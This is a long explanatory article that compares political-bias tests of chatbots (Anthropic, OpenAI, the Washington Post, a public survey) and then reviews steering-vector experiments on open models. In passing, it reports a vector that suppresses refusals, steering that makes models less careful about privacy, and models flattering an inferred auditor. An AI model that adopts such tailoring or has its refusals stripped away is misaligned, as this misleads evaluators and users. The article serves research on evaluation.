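Anthropic treats the first four models as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair than it looks, because Claude's system prompt included instructions on political balance and GPT-5 had no system prompt. In ChatGPT, the model would have had OpenAI's own instructions. Gemini came first without a system prompt, so a model doesn't need one to do well on this test.

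Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused requests. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views most often, but even they did so in only 46% and 35% of responses. Many of the requests were for one side of an argument, though, and a persuasive essay that ignores the other side may be what the user wanted. Refusals were rare, at 5% for Opus, 3% for Sonnet and 9% for Llama, the highest rate.

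Real requests don't come in mirrored pairs, since people on the left and the right tend to ask about different things in different words. The test also includes no follow-up questions and gives every pair equal weight, however often users raise the topic. A chatbot could handle mirrored requests equally well and still serve one side worse in practice, for example by correcting that side's usual vocabulary more often.

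The reply is that the tidiness of the paired requests makes the comparison informative. When two requests differ only in their political side, few other things can explain unequal answers, especially if the inequality recurs in repeated samples. OpenAI's questions sound more like those of real users, but a tester can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the question's slant or its content.

Newer versions of Claude score about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run by AI software. The site could not find how many prompt pairs the test used, what judged the responses, or a confidence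 interval for those scores.

The site also ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own. One judge model rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and another rated each model even-handed on 35. A test this small can't confirm a score of 99%, because a model with a true rate of 95% would fail only about two pairs on average, and one with a true rate of 99% would usually fail none or one.

Scores this close to 100% also make it hard to tell good models apart. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and has published its test prompts, so some of the improvement may come from a closer fit to this test. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

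### The Washington Post and its 30 words

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a June 2026 test in which the Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

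The percentages correspond to 30 answers per model, so GPT-5.5's 80% is 24 answers, and Claude and Grok differ by one answer. Even if the Post had drawn its questions at random, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's percentage on political questions in general would run from about 63% to 90%.

Critics objected most to the instructions that came with the questions. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which hardly any user does. A model that makes one argument in full within that limit has little room for another from the other side. One critic reran the questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the restrictions step by step. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

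| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the Post's full instructions, the rerun gave results similar to the published ones, including 38.0% for Claude. The instructions therefore account for more than half of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers and most of Claude's. Besides the word limit, an instruction not to give "the essay" a title also seemed to make the answers more one-sided, perhaps because people often write essays to argue for one side. The evidence for that explanation is weak, since the differences between the versions were within the margin of error.

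The last row of the table depends on which questions belong in the test. The Post had asked, for example, whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. It counted "no" as left-leaning, although many Republicans would give the same answer. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This left 95 answers per model, apparently out of 150. About 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 one-sided answers, and all 14 of Claude's, were to the excluded questions.

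The Post's measure also counts an answer as balanced if it gives an argument on each side, whatever the question. Only Gemini offered an argument for military conquest, that it could strengthen the US economy, and its answer counted as balanced. A reader might reasonably prefer one of the answers that counted as left-leaning.

The 30-word limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the one-sided answers. All six models had the same limit, and Gemini still presented both sides in 28 of 30 answers. A word limit also doesn't favour the left by itself, so if lack of space were the only cause, we would expect one-sided answers in both directions. GPT-5.5 gave 24 one-sided answers on the left and one on the right.

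This reply shows that the result contains real information about the models, but it doesn't make 80% a good estimate of what ChatGPT users read. The Post measured which argument a model makes when its answer has to be very short. Most users allow longer answers, in which GPT-5.5 mentions the other side much more often.

An answer can include arguments from both sides and still favor one. The critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the 95 answers by stricter standards. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 15.8% gave only left-leaning arguments, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. For Claude's answers, the figures were 0% and 29.5%. An honest report could therefore put the left-leaning share of the same GPT-5.5 answers at about one in six or nearly three in four, depending on the standard.

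### Emphasis inside a balanced answer

Counting the answers that give "both sides" can't show whether one side gets more space. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) examined this in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, and their experiment also tests the objection about length. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They set a limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit.

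For each topic, a professional debater wrote up to seven main arguments per side. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether each answer asserted each argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. The researchers could then see which arguments each tested model kept when space was short and how many words it gave each one when it had plenty of space.

In both situations, all eight models favored left-wing arguments over right-wing ones and libertarian arguments over authoritarian ones. Under the tighter limits, they kept the favored arguments more consistently, and in answers of 150 words or more, they gave them more words. On economic topics, the average score for space was +0.31, compared with +0.06 for a model that treated all the listed arguments alike. If the score is the difference between the two sides' shares, as its baseline suggests, left-wing arguments got about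 66% of the space and right-wing ones 34%.

The models also dismissed the first argument in an answer more often when it was authoritarian (9.6% of the time) than when it was libertarian (2.0%).

These results make it unlikely that the lean in the Post's test came only from the word limit. They also cast some doubt on whether Gemini is as balanced as it appeared. Of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest libertarian lean in the arguments it kept and the second-strongest left-wing lean in the space it gave to economic arguments. It is older and smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the newer model may be better balanced, but counting the sides in its answers could not establish that.

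The economic results are less secure than the social ones, because only nine of the 28 topics had a clear economic left and right. On one measure, the number of listed arguments a model covered, Grok 4 was slightly less left-wing on economics than a model that treated every argument alike. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan didn't judge whether the arguments were sound. If one side's arguments on a topic are better, a good answer might reasonably give them more space.

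### Ten thousand American readers

In the survey of 24 models mentioned earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide what counts as slanted. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, in head-to-head comparisons.

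Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Because the parties largely agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan suspicion. Raters perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. On average, they saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as practically neutral.

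For example, when asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the punishment should be abolished and that human life is always valuable. It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters perceived the answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful" more often. Raters perceived less slant in them, considered them better and trusted them more. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. A one-line instruction can thus change the test result, so it is important to know what instructions a product already contains.

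What the instruction changed in the texts is less clear. A model can sound more neutral by adding fairer arguments, or by adding words such as "complex" to the arguments it already had. Raters may respond to either change. Counting the space given to each side before and after the instruction, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan do, would help distinguish the two changes.

Perceived neutrality is also different from accuracy, as Hall acknowledges. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) gives the example of a 2024 answer in which Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. A chatbot that treats a question as open when it has an answer is wrong, even if readers consider it neutral.

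Hall argues that companies should not grade their own models, because the public has little reason to trust their ratings and because models' judgments of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. This is a fair criticism of the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which each used one of their own models as the main judge. Using such a judge doesn't prove that the scores were biased towards the companies' own models, and Anthropic's judge gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than either Claude model.

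The rankings from the different tests agree in part. Google's models did best in the survey, the Post's test and Anthropic's test, and OpenAI's did worse in all three, a pattern that is hard to attribute to one judge or one set of questions. The results for Grok and DeepSeek are less consistent. Grok was the most left-slanted model when Hall and colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, but it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test. DeepSeek was practically neutral in the first survey, but 70% of its answers in the Post's test were left-only. Both companies had released new versions in between, so the models may have changed, but the tests also set different tasks.

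### How closely the tests match the products

All four teams wanted their tests to be closer to real use than a questionnaire is. The table compares their settings with those a user of the product would have.

| Test | System prompt | Web search | Earlier conversation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, written prompts | Not specified | Excluded | None in the published examples | US English |
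| OpenAI, real traffic | The product's own | Not specified | Real conversations | Not specified |
| Anthropic | The product's own for Claude, Grok and Llama, none for GPT-5 and Gemini | Not mentioned | None | English, mostly US politics |
| The Washington Post | The Post's writing instructions | Not mentioned | None | English, US politics |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | The researchers' own, with and without a request for neutrality | Not mentioned | None | English, US politics |

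Only the sample of real traffic matches the product by design, and OpenAI has reported just one number from it. The other tests differ most from the product in web search. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that when it asked Claude more than 600 questions about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The answer to such a question depends on the pages the model finds, and a test without search would not detect any slant in its choice of sources. The difference between test and product is probably smaller for questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, because a model can answer them without looking anything up.

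Conversation history could also matter, because of the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel describe in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. A single anonymous question gives a model little to adapt to, whereas a real user may have spent weeks discussing gun shows or union meetings with it. If the model retains those conversations, a conservative and a progressive could get different answers to the same question, and neither would see the answer a tester gets. Hall and colleagues have left personalization for later work.

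The results also cover only US politics. OpenAI says its early results show the same five kinds of bias in other regions. That supports using the same scoring rules elsewhere, but the amount or direction of the bias could still differ. The Swedish writing tasks are closer to what a voter outside the United States might ask for, though their prompts didn't come from real users either.

### How the low figures and the high ones fit together

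Tests of the same chatbot can produce very different rates of bias without any of them being false. Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, of which 500 answer questions about contested policies, and 80 of those give only left-leaning arguments. The developer's judge applies a strict threshold and flags only those 80, so the developer reports a rate of 0.008%. A newspaper that asks the same 500 questions reports 16%. If the newspaper adds a 30-word limit, it might report 80%, and if it counts any preference as bias, it might report 73%.

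Anthropic's high scores are compatible with the Post's results for a different reason. A chatbot can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, and still argue for abolition when someone asks what the country should do. It would score as even-handed on the mirrored test, but the Post would count its answer as left-leaning. The two measures also overlap a little. By Anthropic's count, Opus 4.1 left out opposing views in more than half of its responses. That is a larger share than the Post's 43% for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had often asked for only one side.

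The right test depends on the claim. Anthropic's design suits a company that promises to help users of all parties equally, and OpenAI's written prompts suit one that worries about angry users. The Post's questions would be useful for a claim about which side a chatbot takes by default if they had no word limit and a better selection of topics. Of the four tests, only the survey can support a claim about public perception, but its result could change with the public's views even if the models stayed the same.

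None of these tests shows how often a chatbot's political answers are slanted in real conversations, which is the figure that would matter most to someone who uses a chatbot to think about politics. OpenAI could calculate it from the traffic sample it already has by dividing the number of biased responses by the number of political responses instead of by the total. The result would still depend on the judge and the threshold, but readers would no longer have to guess how many of the responses were political.

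## Experiments on steered models

Researchers who steer a model know they have changed something inside it, so they can also use the experiment to check the political bias test itself. If the score stays the same, the steering may have been too weak, or the test may not detect its effect. A change in the score may reflect a shift in the model's politics, but the model may also just be agreeing more often or hedging less.

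### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers, typically a few dozen of them. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as its input. To build a steering vector, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of texts through the model, such as conservative and liberal statements, and averages the activations at one layer for each set. The vector is the difference:

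v = mean activation on conservative texts − mean activation on liberal texts

While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h at that layer:

h' = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. With this vector, a positive α pushes toward conservative text and a negative one toward liberal text.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) on conservative texts and (1, 2) on liberal ones. The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Adding it at a strength of 1 changes an activation of (1.5, 4) to (3.5, 4). The second number stays the same because its average was the same for both sets of texts. The vector includes every average difference between the sets, intended or not. If the conservative texts were also angrier, adding the vector would make the model's writing angrier too.

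A persona prompt changes only the text that the model reads. Any user can write one, but the model can refuse it or treat it as a role to play. A steering vector changes the model's activations without adding any words, and its strength can be adjusted. It requires access to those activations, so outside researchers mostly use it on open models. It can also push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, and the model then writes nonsense.

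### Emotion vectors and the Wahl-O-Mat

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested whether steering a model's emotions changes its political answers by giving steered models the Wahl-O-Mat in their 2026 workshop paper, *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. On Mistral-7B, vectors for positive emotions shifted answers to individual statements to the left, and vectors for negative emotions shifted them to the right. But the ranking of the parties by how well they matched the model did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions.

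Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias appears in concrete policy questions rather than in partisan identity, but the result may have a simpler explanation in the Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule. With 38 statements, a party can earn up to 76 points. If steering moves one answer from "neutral" to "agree", a party that agrees gains a point and a party that disagrees loses one, so the gap between them changes by 2 points. A party with a lead of 10 points, or about 13 percentage points, would still lead after four such changes and be tied after five. A move to the left also raises the scores of several left-wing parties at once, without changing their order. The ranking can therefore stay the same while a good number of answers change, whether or not the model has anything like a partisan identity.

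The leftward push could also occur because a vector for a positive emotion makes the model agree with more statements of any kind. That would look like a move to the left if agreement is more often the left-wing answer.

Mistral was the only model on which the experiment could show much. Qwen-2.5-7B gave practically the same answer every time to 34 of the 38 statements (89%), and Gemma-2-9B did so for 36 (95%), so steering could visibly change Qwen's answers to only four statements and Gemma's to only two.

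When a model strongly favors one answer, steering can change the model internally without changing that answer. For a choice between two options, the probability of agreement is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score for "agree" minus the score for "disagree". In the table, a hypothetical steering vector lowers d by 3 for both statements.

| Statement | d before | Agreement before | d after | Agreement after |
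|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 8 | 99.97% | 5 | 99.3% |
| Open | 1 | 73% | -2 | 12% |

The vector changed the scores by the same amount in both cases. A tester who samples the locked statement ten times will most likely see ten agreements both before and after steering, and may report that the steering had no effect. Users who ask the same yes-or-no question would see no effect either, but the tester still wouldn't know what would happen if users asked for an essay.

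Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector from the contrast between deontological reasoning, which judges an act by duties and rules, and consequentialist reasoning, which judges it by its results. On Mistral, the vector changed answers to moral scenarios in the predicted direction, with a correlation of -0.97 between steering strength and moral stance (p = 0.011 for the average slope). It did not change answers on either of the study's two political instruments. Compared with the emotion result, this shows that a vector can affect answers on its own subject without affecting political ones. On Gemma, the same kind of vector had no effect even on the moral scenarios. A political test of that vector would also have found no effect, but this would not have been evidence about politics.

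### A political vector on the Political Compass

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) built vectors for political leaning directly from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the output of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, rather than the whole activation of a layer. They tested how well the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads could be used to distinguish the two kinds of text, and steered the best 256.

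They then gave the model the Political Compass Test as a forced choice at temperature zero, with 11 wordings of the prompt. In English, the scores moved toward the intended side under every wording, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular prompt. Vectors made from English texts also shifted the scores in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Gurgurov and colleagues steered the models strongly, with a main setting of 25 standard deviations of each head's normal activity along the vector. In some languages, many answers became unusable. The table shows the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers at that setting.

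| Language | Without steering | Steered toward conservative | Steered toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The paper's table labels these figures as counts, but its text quotes similar figures as percentages. Under liberal steering in Turkish, the model therefore stopped answering about half of the 62 statements if the figures are counts, or about a third if they are percentages. In both cases, the scores before and after steering are based on different sets of statements, so part of the shift may come from which questions the model stopped answering. The direction of steering also matters, since the model left many statements unanswered under liberal steering in Turkish but under conservative steering in Romanian. The English result is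 far more reliable because the model kept answering.

### One direction, several tasks

A shift on the Political Compass doesn't show whether the model would also write differently. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, scored free text instead. They had three 7-billion-parameter models begin statements as each of 552 US politicians, most of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. For every attention head, they then fitted a linear formula that uses the head's activations to predict a politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. For politicians left out of the fitting, the predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the true positions. They used the formula's coefficients as the steering vector.

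Kim and colleagues fitted these formulas only to politicians, but the formulas also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than a memorised list of names.

The models wrote 1,134 short texts on nine issues at seven steering strengths from -30 to +30. GPT-4o rated the texts' slant, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with the average rating of ten people, some from each party and some from neither (an intraclass correlation of 0.91). With enough attention heads steered, the correlation between strength and slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a linear fit, strength accounts for about 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 and about 15% for each of the other two. Steering reliably shifted the average slant, but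 a single text could still have almost any slant.

Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. The prompt started each answer with "I believe that", so the models had to take a position. A chatbot that normally sets out both sides might respond less to the same steering vector, or might give one side more space.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used the same method on three other tasks. In one, models labelled 240 policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labelled more statements conservative, and when steered to the right, it labelled more liberal, as if its centre had moved the same way. If a language model used as a judge had a shifted viewpoint, it would move every score in the opposite direction.

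Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse, labelling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang suggests that this model does not separate its own position from the text's. The evidence for this is thin, because the result depended on how many attention heads Zhang steered. The correlation between steering strength and label was +0.94 with 64 heads but -0.55 with 32. Each correlation also comes from only seven averages, so a high value shows that the trend is steady but not that it is large.

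The prompt in the voting task asked which candidate a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal nearly always voted for Biden, whatever the steering. Zhang suggests from these weak effects that voting may depend on different internal directions from political language. However, the word "liberal" in the prompt largely determines the answer, which makes the question close to a locked item. The conservative's vote varied more, and some of that variation is harder to explain, since steering Llama 2 to the right made its conservative more likely to choose Biden. Steering hardly changed Qwen 2.5's votes. Zhang's 2026 thesis of the same title similarly found robust effects on perception tasks and uneven effects on simulated votes.

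The remaining task most resembles a real product. Zhang told Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements in politically neutral language, and GPT-5 judged the results. When steered to the left, the model added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a mild sentence about transgender students' privacy and safety. When steered to the right, it produced rewrites that leaned conservative but were often incoherent. In both cases the prompt had already introduced the rewrite as "a neutral version", so a user of such a tool would have had no warning of the slant.

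### Larger effects on forced choice than in free text

None of these experiments scored one steering method in both formats. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, did. A conceptor is a matrix C that multiplies the activation instead of a vector that is added to it. In its gentler form, the new activation is

h' = (1 − β)h + βCh

where β is the strength. The matrix keeps the directions in which the training texts have strong activations and shrinks the others. The researchers computed it from left-leaning and right-leaning sentences together, so it is meant to strengthen political content in general, not to push toward one side.

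Gemma-2-2B answered 300 forced-choice questions, each with one left-leaning answer, one right-leaning answer and two neutral ones. The conceptor raised the share of left-leaning choices from 70% to 84%. It also cut the neutral choices from 8% to zero, which accounts for part of the rise. If those neutral choices had split in the same proportion as the rest, the left-leaning share would have risen to 76% without any change in the model's political leaning.

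The effect was clearer in a second run, where the conceptor made the model take sides more often but hardly changed which side it took. With a prompt that began "You are a republican", the conceptor raised the left-leaning share from 50.3% to 54.0% and the right-leaning share from 44.0% to 46.0%. Dividing the neutral answers between the two sides in proportion to their original shares would have given almost the same result, 53.3% and 46.7%.

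For free-text answers, the researchers measured the win ratio, which is how often a classifier scored the steered answer higher than the unsteered one. A ratio of 0.5 means no effect. On 500 prompts, the same Gemma model had a win ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval about 0.49 to 0.57), which is compatible with no effect. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma had a ratio of 0.60, clearly above chance.

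Earlier in the study, the best setting in a grid of about a thousand had scored 0.74 on the small model, in a test of only 50 prompts. If a thousand independent settings had no effect, the highest score expected by chance would be about 0.73. The real settings resembled one another, so chance alone would probably produce a lower maximum, but the fall to 0.53 on new prompts is what one would expect when a setting is chosen for having the highest score.

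The low win ratio that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found may mean that the conceptor had a weak effect, or that their measure cancelled out a stronger one. The classifier's score was the probability of "left" minus the probability of "right", and half of the prompts came from each side. If the conceptor made left-leaning prompts produce more left-leaning text and right-leaning prompts more right-leaning text, it would raise half of the scores and lower the other half, and the win ratio would stay near 0.5.

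Steering vectors can still work in free text, though. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* reports that mean-difference vectors changed personality traits in open-ended writing more than personality prompts did in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Earlier comparisons had favoured prompting. According to the paper, existing methods search a restricted range of strengths in uncalibrated units, and so may miss the best one. A vector with a weak effect at one strength may therefore have a stronger effect at another.

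### What persona prompts change

*Navigating the digital spectrum* has the most detailed results on persona prompts. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave their eight models five political personas, using either a short label or a longer description of the persona's principles, and varied the wording and format as in the rest of their study. For each statement of the Political Compass Test, they checked which way the model's most likely answer pointed. The table averages their results for four of the personas over seven models, leaving out the smallest Gemma because its answers pointed each way half the time under every persona.

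| Persona | Economic answers that point left | Social answers that point libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 63% |
| Centrist | 60% | 63% |
| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% |
| Libertarian right | 32% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 52% |

*Navigating the digital spectrum* describes the authoritarian-left persona as a specific failure. The models' economic answers moved left as instructed, but only 48% of their social answers were authoritarian, slightly below chance. Compared with the same models without a persona, however, the prompt raised the share of authoritarian social answers by about 10 percentage points, nearly as much as the 12-point rise in left-leaning economic answers. The models already leaned left on economic questions, but they leaned away from authoritarian positions on social ones, so the prompt had to overcome that lean first.

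Their starting lean can't be the whole reason, because the libertarian-right persona moved 30 points of the economic answers against that lean. The models seem to resist authoritarian social positions, at least when combined with left-wing economics. Debevc and colleagues leave open whether the cause is safety training, a shortage of such views in the training data or something else.

Under this persona, the largest Gemma model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 87% of the social statements, but only 53% of its answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. Strong answers on opposite sides would largely cancel out, so the coordinates alone could make the model look moderate.

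The centrist persona, by contrast, mostly made the same model's answers milder without changing which side they took. Strong answers fell from 61% to 21% on economic statements and from 57% to 26% on social ones. But the share of left-leaning economic answers fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of libertarian social answers hardly changed. A company that added "answer as a centrist" to its system prompt could see its chatbot's Political Compass score move toward zero and wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become more balanced.

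A persona that changes a model's answers to a questionnaire may also have little effect on a practical task. The same researchers had the models look for hate speech in 13,320 texts, and found that the persona mattered much less than the size of the model and the group that the text was about. They also had the models classify attitudes toward 30 debate topics, and the models' labels matched the correct ones most closely with no persona or the centrist one. They conclude that a position on the compass doesn't translate simply into bias in such tasks.

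When a model is told to answer as a political party, the test partly measures whether the model knows the party's platform, particularly for parties of the centre. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment of this kind by Batzner and colleagues, in which six commercial models took the Wahl-O-Mat in the role of a German party. A model that fails to answer like the FDP may be hard to steer, or it may not know the FDP's positions. The 2026 audit avoids this problem by giving seven commercial models ideological statements instead of party names, in twelve framings at three levels of intensity. However, it measures only positions on political axes and acknowledges that it can't detect side effects on anything else.

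### Changes that nobody intended

Those side effects can be political even when the steering has another purpose. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the unintended effects of steering, found that steering models on hallucination also shifted their political views. A developer who wants a more truthful model would have no obvious reason to test its political views, and so could change its answers on taxes or immigration without noticing.

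*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a similar accident in election simulations, where a model predicts how people with given profiles would vote. One of the methods the researchers tried for representing voters more fairly was a steering vector, but it encoded demographic identity instead of accuracy and pushed the whole simulated electorate toward the Democrats. The Democrats' share rose by 7 points at the strength the researchers used, and at higher strengths nearly all the predictions went to one party. A test at only one strength would miss this pattern, because the model would appear either to lean modestly or to ignore the voter's profile, depending on the strength chosen.

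Emotion vectors also have wide-ranging side effects. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* reports that steering toward joy made models more vulnerable to false claims in the prompt, less careful about privacy, and more prone to preferential bias. Steering toward anger made them more toxic but better at preventing information leaks. The political shift that Hollbeck and colleagues found may therefore be one of many changes an emotion vector causes, rather than evidence of a special link between mood and politics.

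Anthropic reported this problem before most of these studies, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). It steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with features, which are directions that a separate program finds automatically instead of by contrasting two sets of texts. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering changed the model's social biases without much harm to its abilities. Even within that range, some features changed biases that seemed unrelated to their labels.

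Steering too strongly degrades the text. Kim and colleagues stopped at a strength of 30 because stronger steering made the essays incoherent, and Zhang had to stay at 20 in the voting task. These strengths can't be compared across studies because each defines the size of its vector differently. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if it more than doubled the average length of the output, usually because the model repeated itself. By that measure, 58% of settings were degenerate when they added the average activation of the training sentences, and 30% when they first subtracted the average for random sentences. With conceptors, 13% of settings were degenerate in the gentler form and 38% when the method replaced the activation outright. The measure would miss nonsense of normal length, so these figures are probably too low.

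A forced-choice test can't detect this damage if it uses only the probabilities of the answer labels. A model that could no longer write a sentence would still assign some probability to A, B, C and D, and so would still get a score. Free text can show the damage, but a judge may misinterpret it. If steering to the right makes the text incoherent, as in Zhang's rewriting task, and the judge rates incoherent text as neutral, the model will seem harder to move to the right than it is.

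### A partisan direction behind neutral answers

Companies train their chatbots to sound neutral partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model further. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after such training, and concludes that the training changes how the model behaves but leaves its internal partisan structure intact.

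Tam also amplified or removed the partisan component while a model was writing. The model reversed its stance in some answers and changed its register in others, and it sometimes invented authorities to support what it wrote.

A model can have an intact partisan direction without holding a hidden opinion, because it has to represent partisanship in order to recognise it, just as a political reporter has to know which phrases belong to which party. The vectors of Kim and colleagues could place Fox News on the right, and a chatbot without that knowledge would be worse at summarising the news fairly. Amplifying the direction doesn't show whether the model holds an opinion, because a strong enough push along almost any direction will change the text. Removing the direction is more informative, because if an answer then changes, the partisan component was already contributing to it.

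People who use a closed chatbot can't add vectors to its activations, but Tam's account suggests that something in an ordinary conversation might move the model along the same direction, because it ties the partisan structure to how models encode information about their users. If so, this could be one way a chatbot adapts to a user's politics over a long conversation, and a questionnaire given in a new conversation would miss it.

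## How to design a test of a steered model

Suppose a company runs an open model as a chatbot for German customers and plans to make it sound more cheerful by adding a steering vector for joy. Hollbeck and colleagues found that emotion vectors can also shift political answers. A tester who runs the Wahl-O-Mat just once with the vector and once without it could easily miss a real change or report a false one. Ten steps make the test more reliable, and each guards against a particular error.

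### 1. State the claim and the use

The tester starts by writing down a claim that the results could refute, such as "At the strength we plan to use, the joy vector changes the share of right-wing answers on the Wahl-O-Mat by less than 5 percentage points." Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to run several measures and report only one that changed, or only one that stayed the same.

The tester should also record the task, because a vector's effect in one setting does not reliably predict its effect in another. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered the same models in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools over several turns. For each setting, Pinto estimated the strength at which a vector reaches half of its full effect. For a vector that suppresses refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, that strength was 17.0 in chat but 6.2 in the agent. A strength of 10 would therefore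 produce less than half of the full effect in chat but more than half in the agent. For another vector, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, the half-effect strength was slightly higher in the agent than in chat.

The effect of steering also depends on the kind of text the model writes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences and tuned them on short questions. Many of the vectors had much less effect when the models wrote summaries or emails, although the one for "tweet style" had more. If customers will ask the cheerful chatbot to summarise party programmes, the test should include summaries.

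### 2. Count the locked items before steering

Next, the tester samples the unsteered model repeatedly, using the product's own temperature, system prompt and answer format, and reports the share of locked items. Without that share, readers often misread a null result. Qwen-2.5-7B was locked on 34 of the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, so an unchanged score on that model is weak evidence about the vector. A run at temperature zero can't show which items are locked, because every statement then gets the same answer each time.

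Ten samples per statement are too few to show that an answer is locked. A model that agrees with a statement 80% of the time will agree ten times in a row about 11% of the time. If all 38 statements were like that, about four would look locked by chance. Fifty identical answers are better evidence, because the 95% upper bound on the probability of any other answer is then about 6%.

### Four open statements out of 38

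Suppose the company's model also has 34 locked statements, and that it gives the right-wing answer about half the time on the other four. The joy vector lowers that share by 0.2 on each of the four and leaves the rest alone. The overall share then changes by

4 × 0.2 / 38 ≈ 0.021

Locked statements add practically no sampling noise. With k samples per statement in each condition, the standard error of the difference is therefore

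√(2 × 4 × 0.25 / k) / 38

| Samples per statement | Overall shift | Standard error | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 3.6 |

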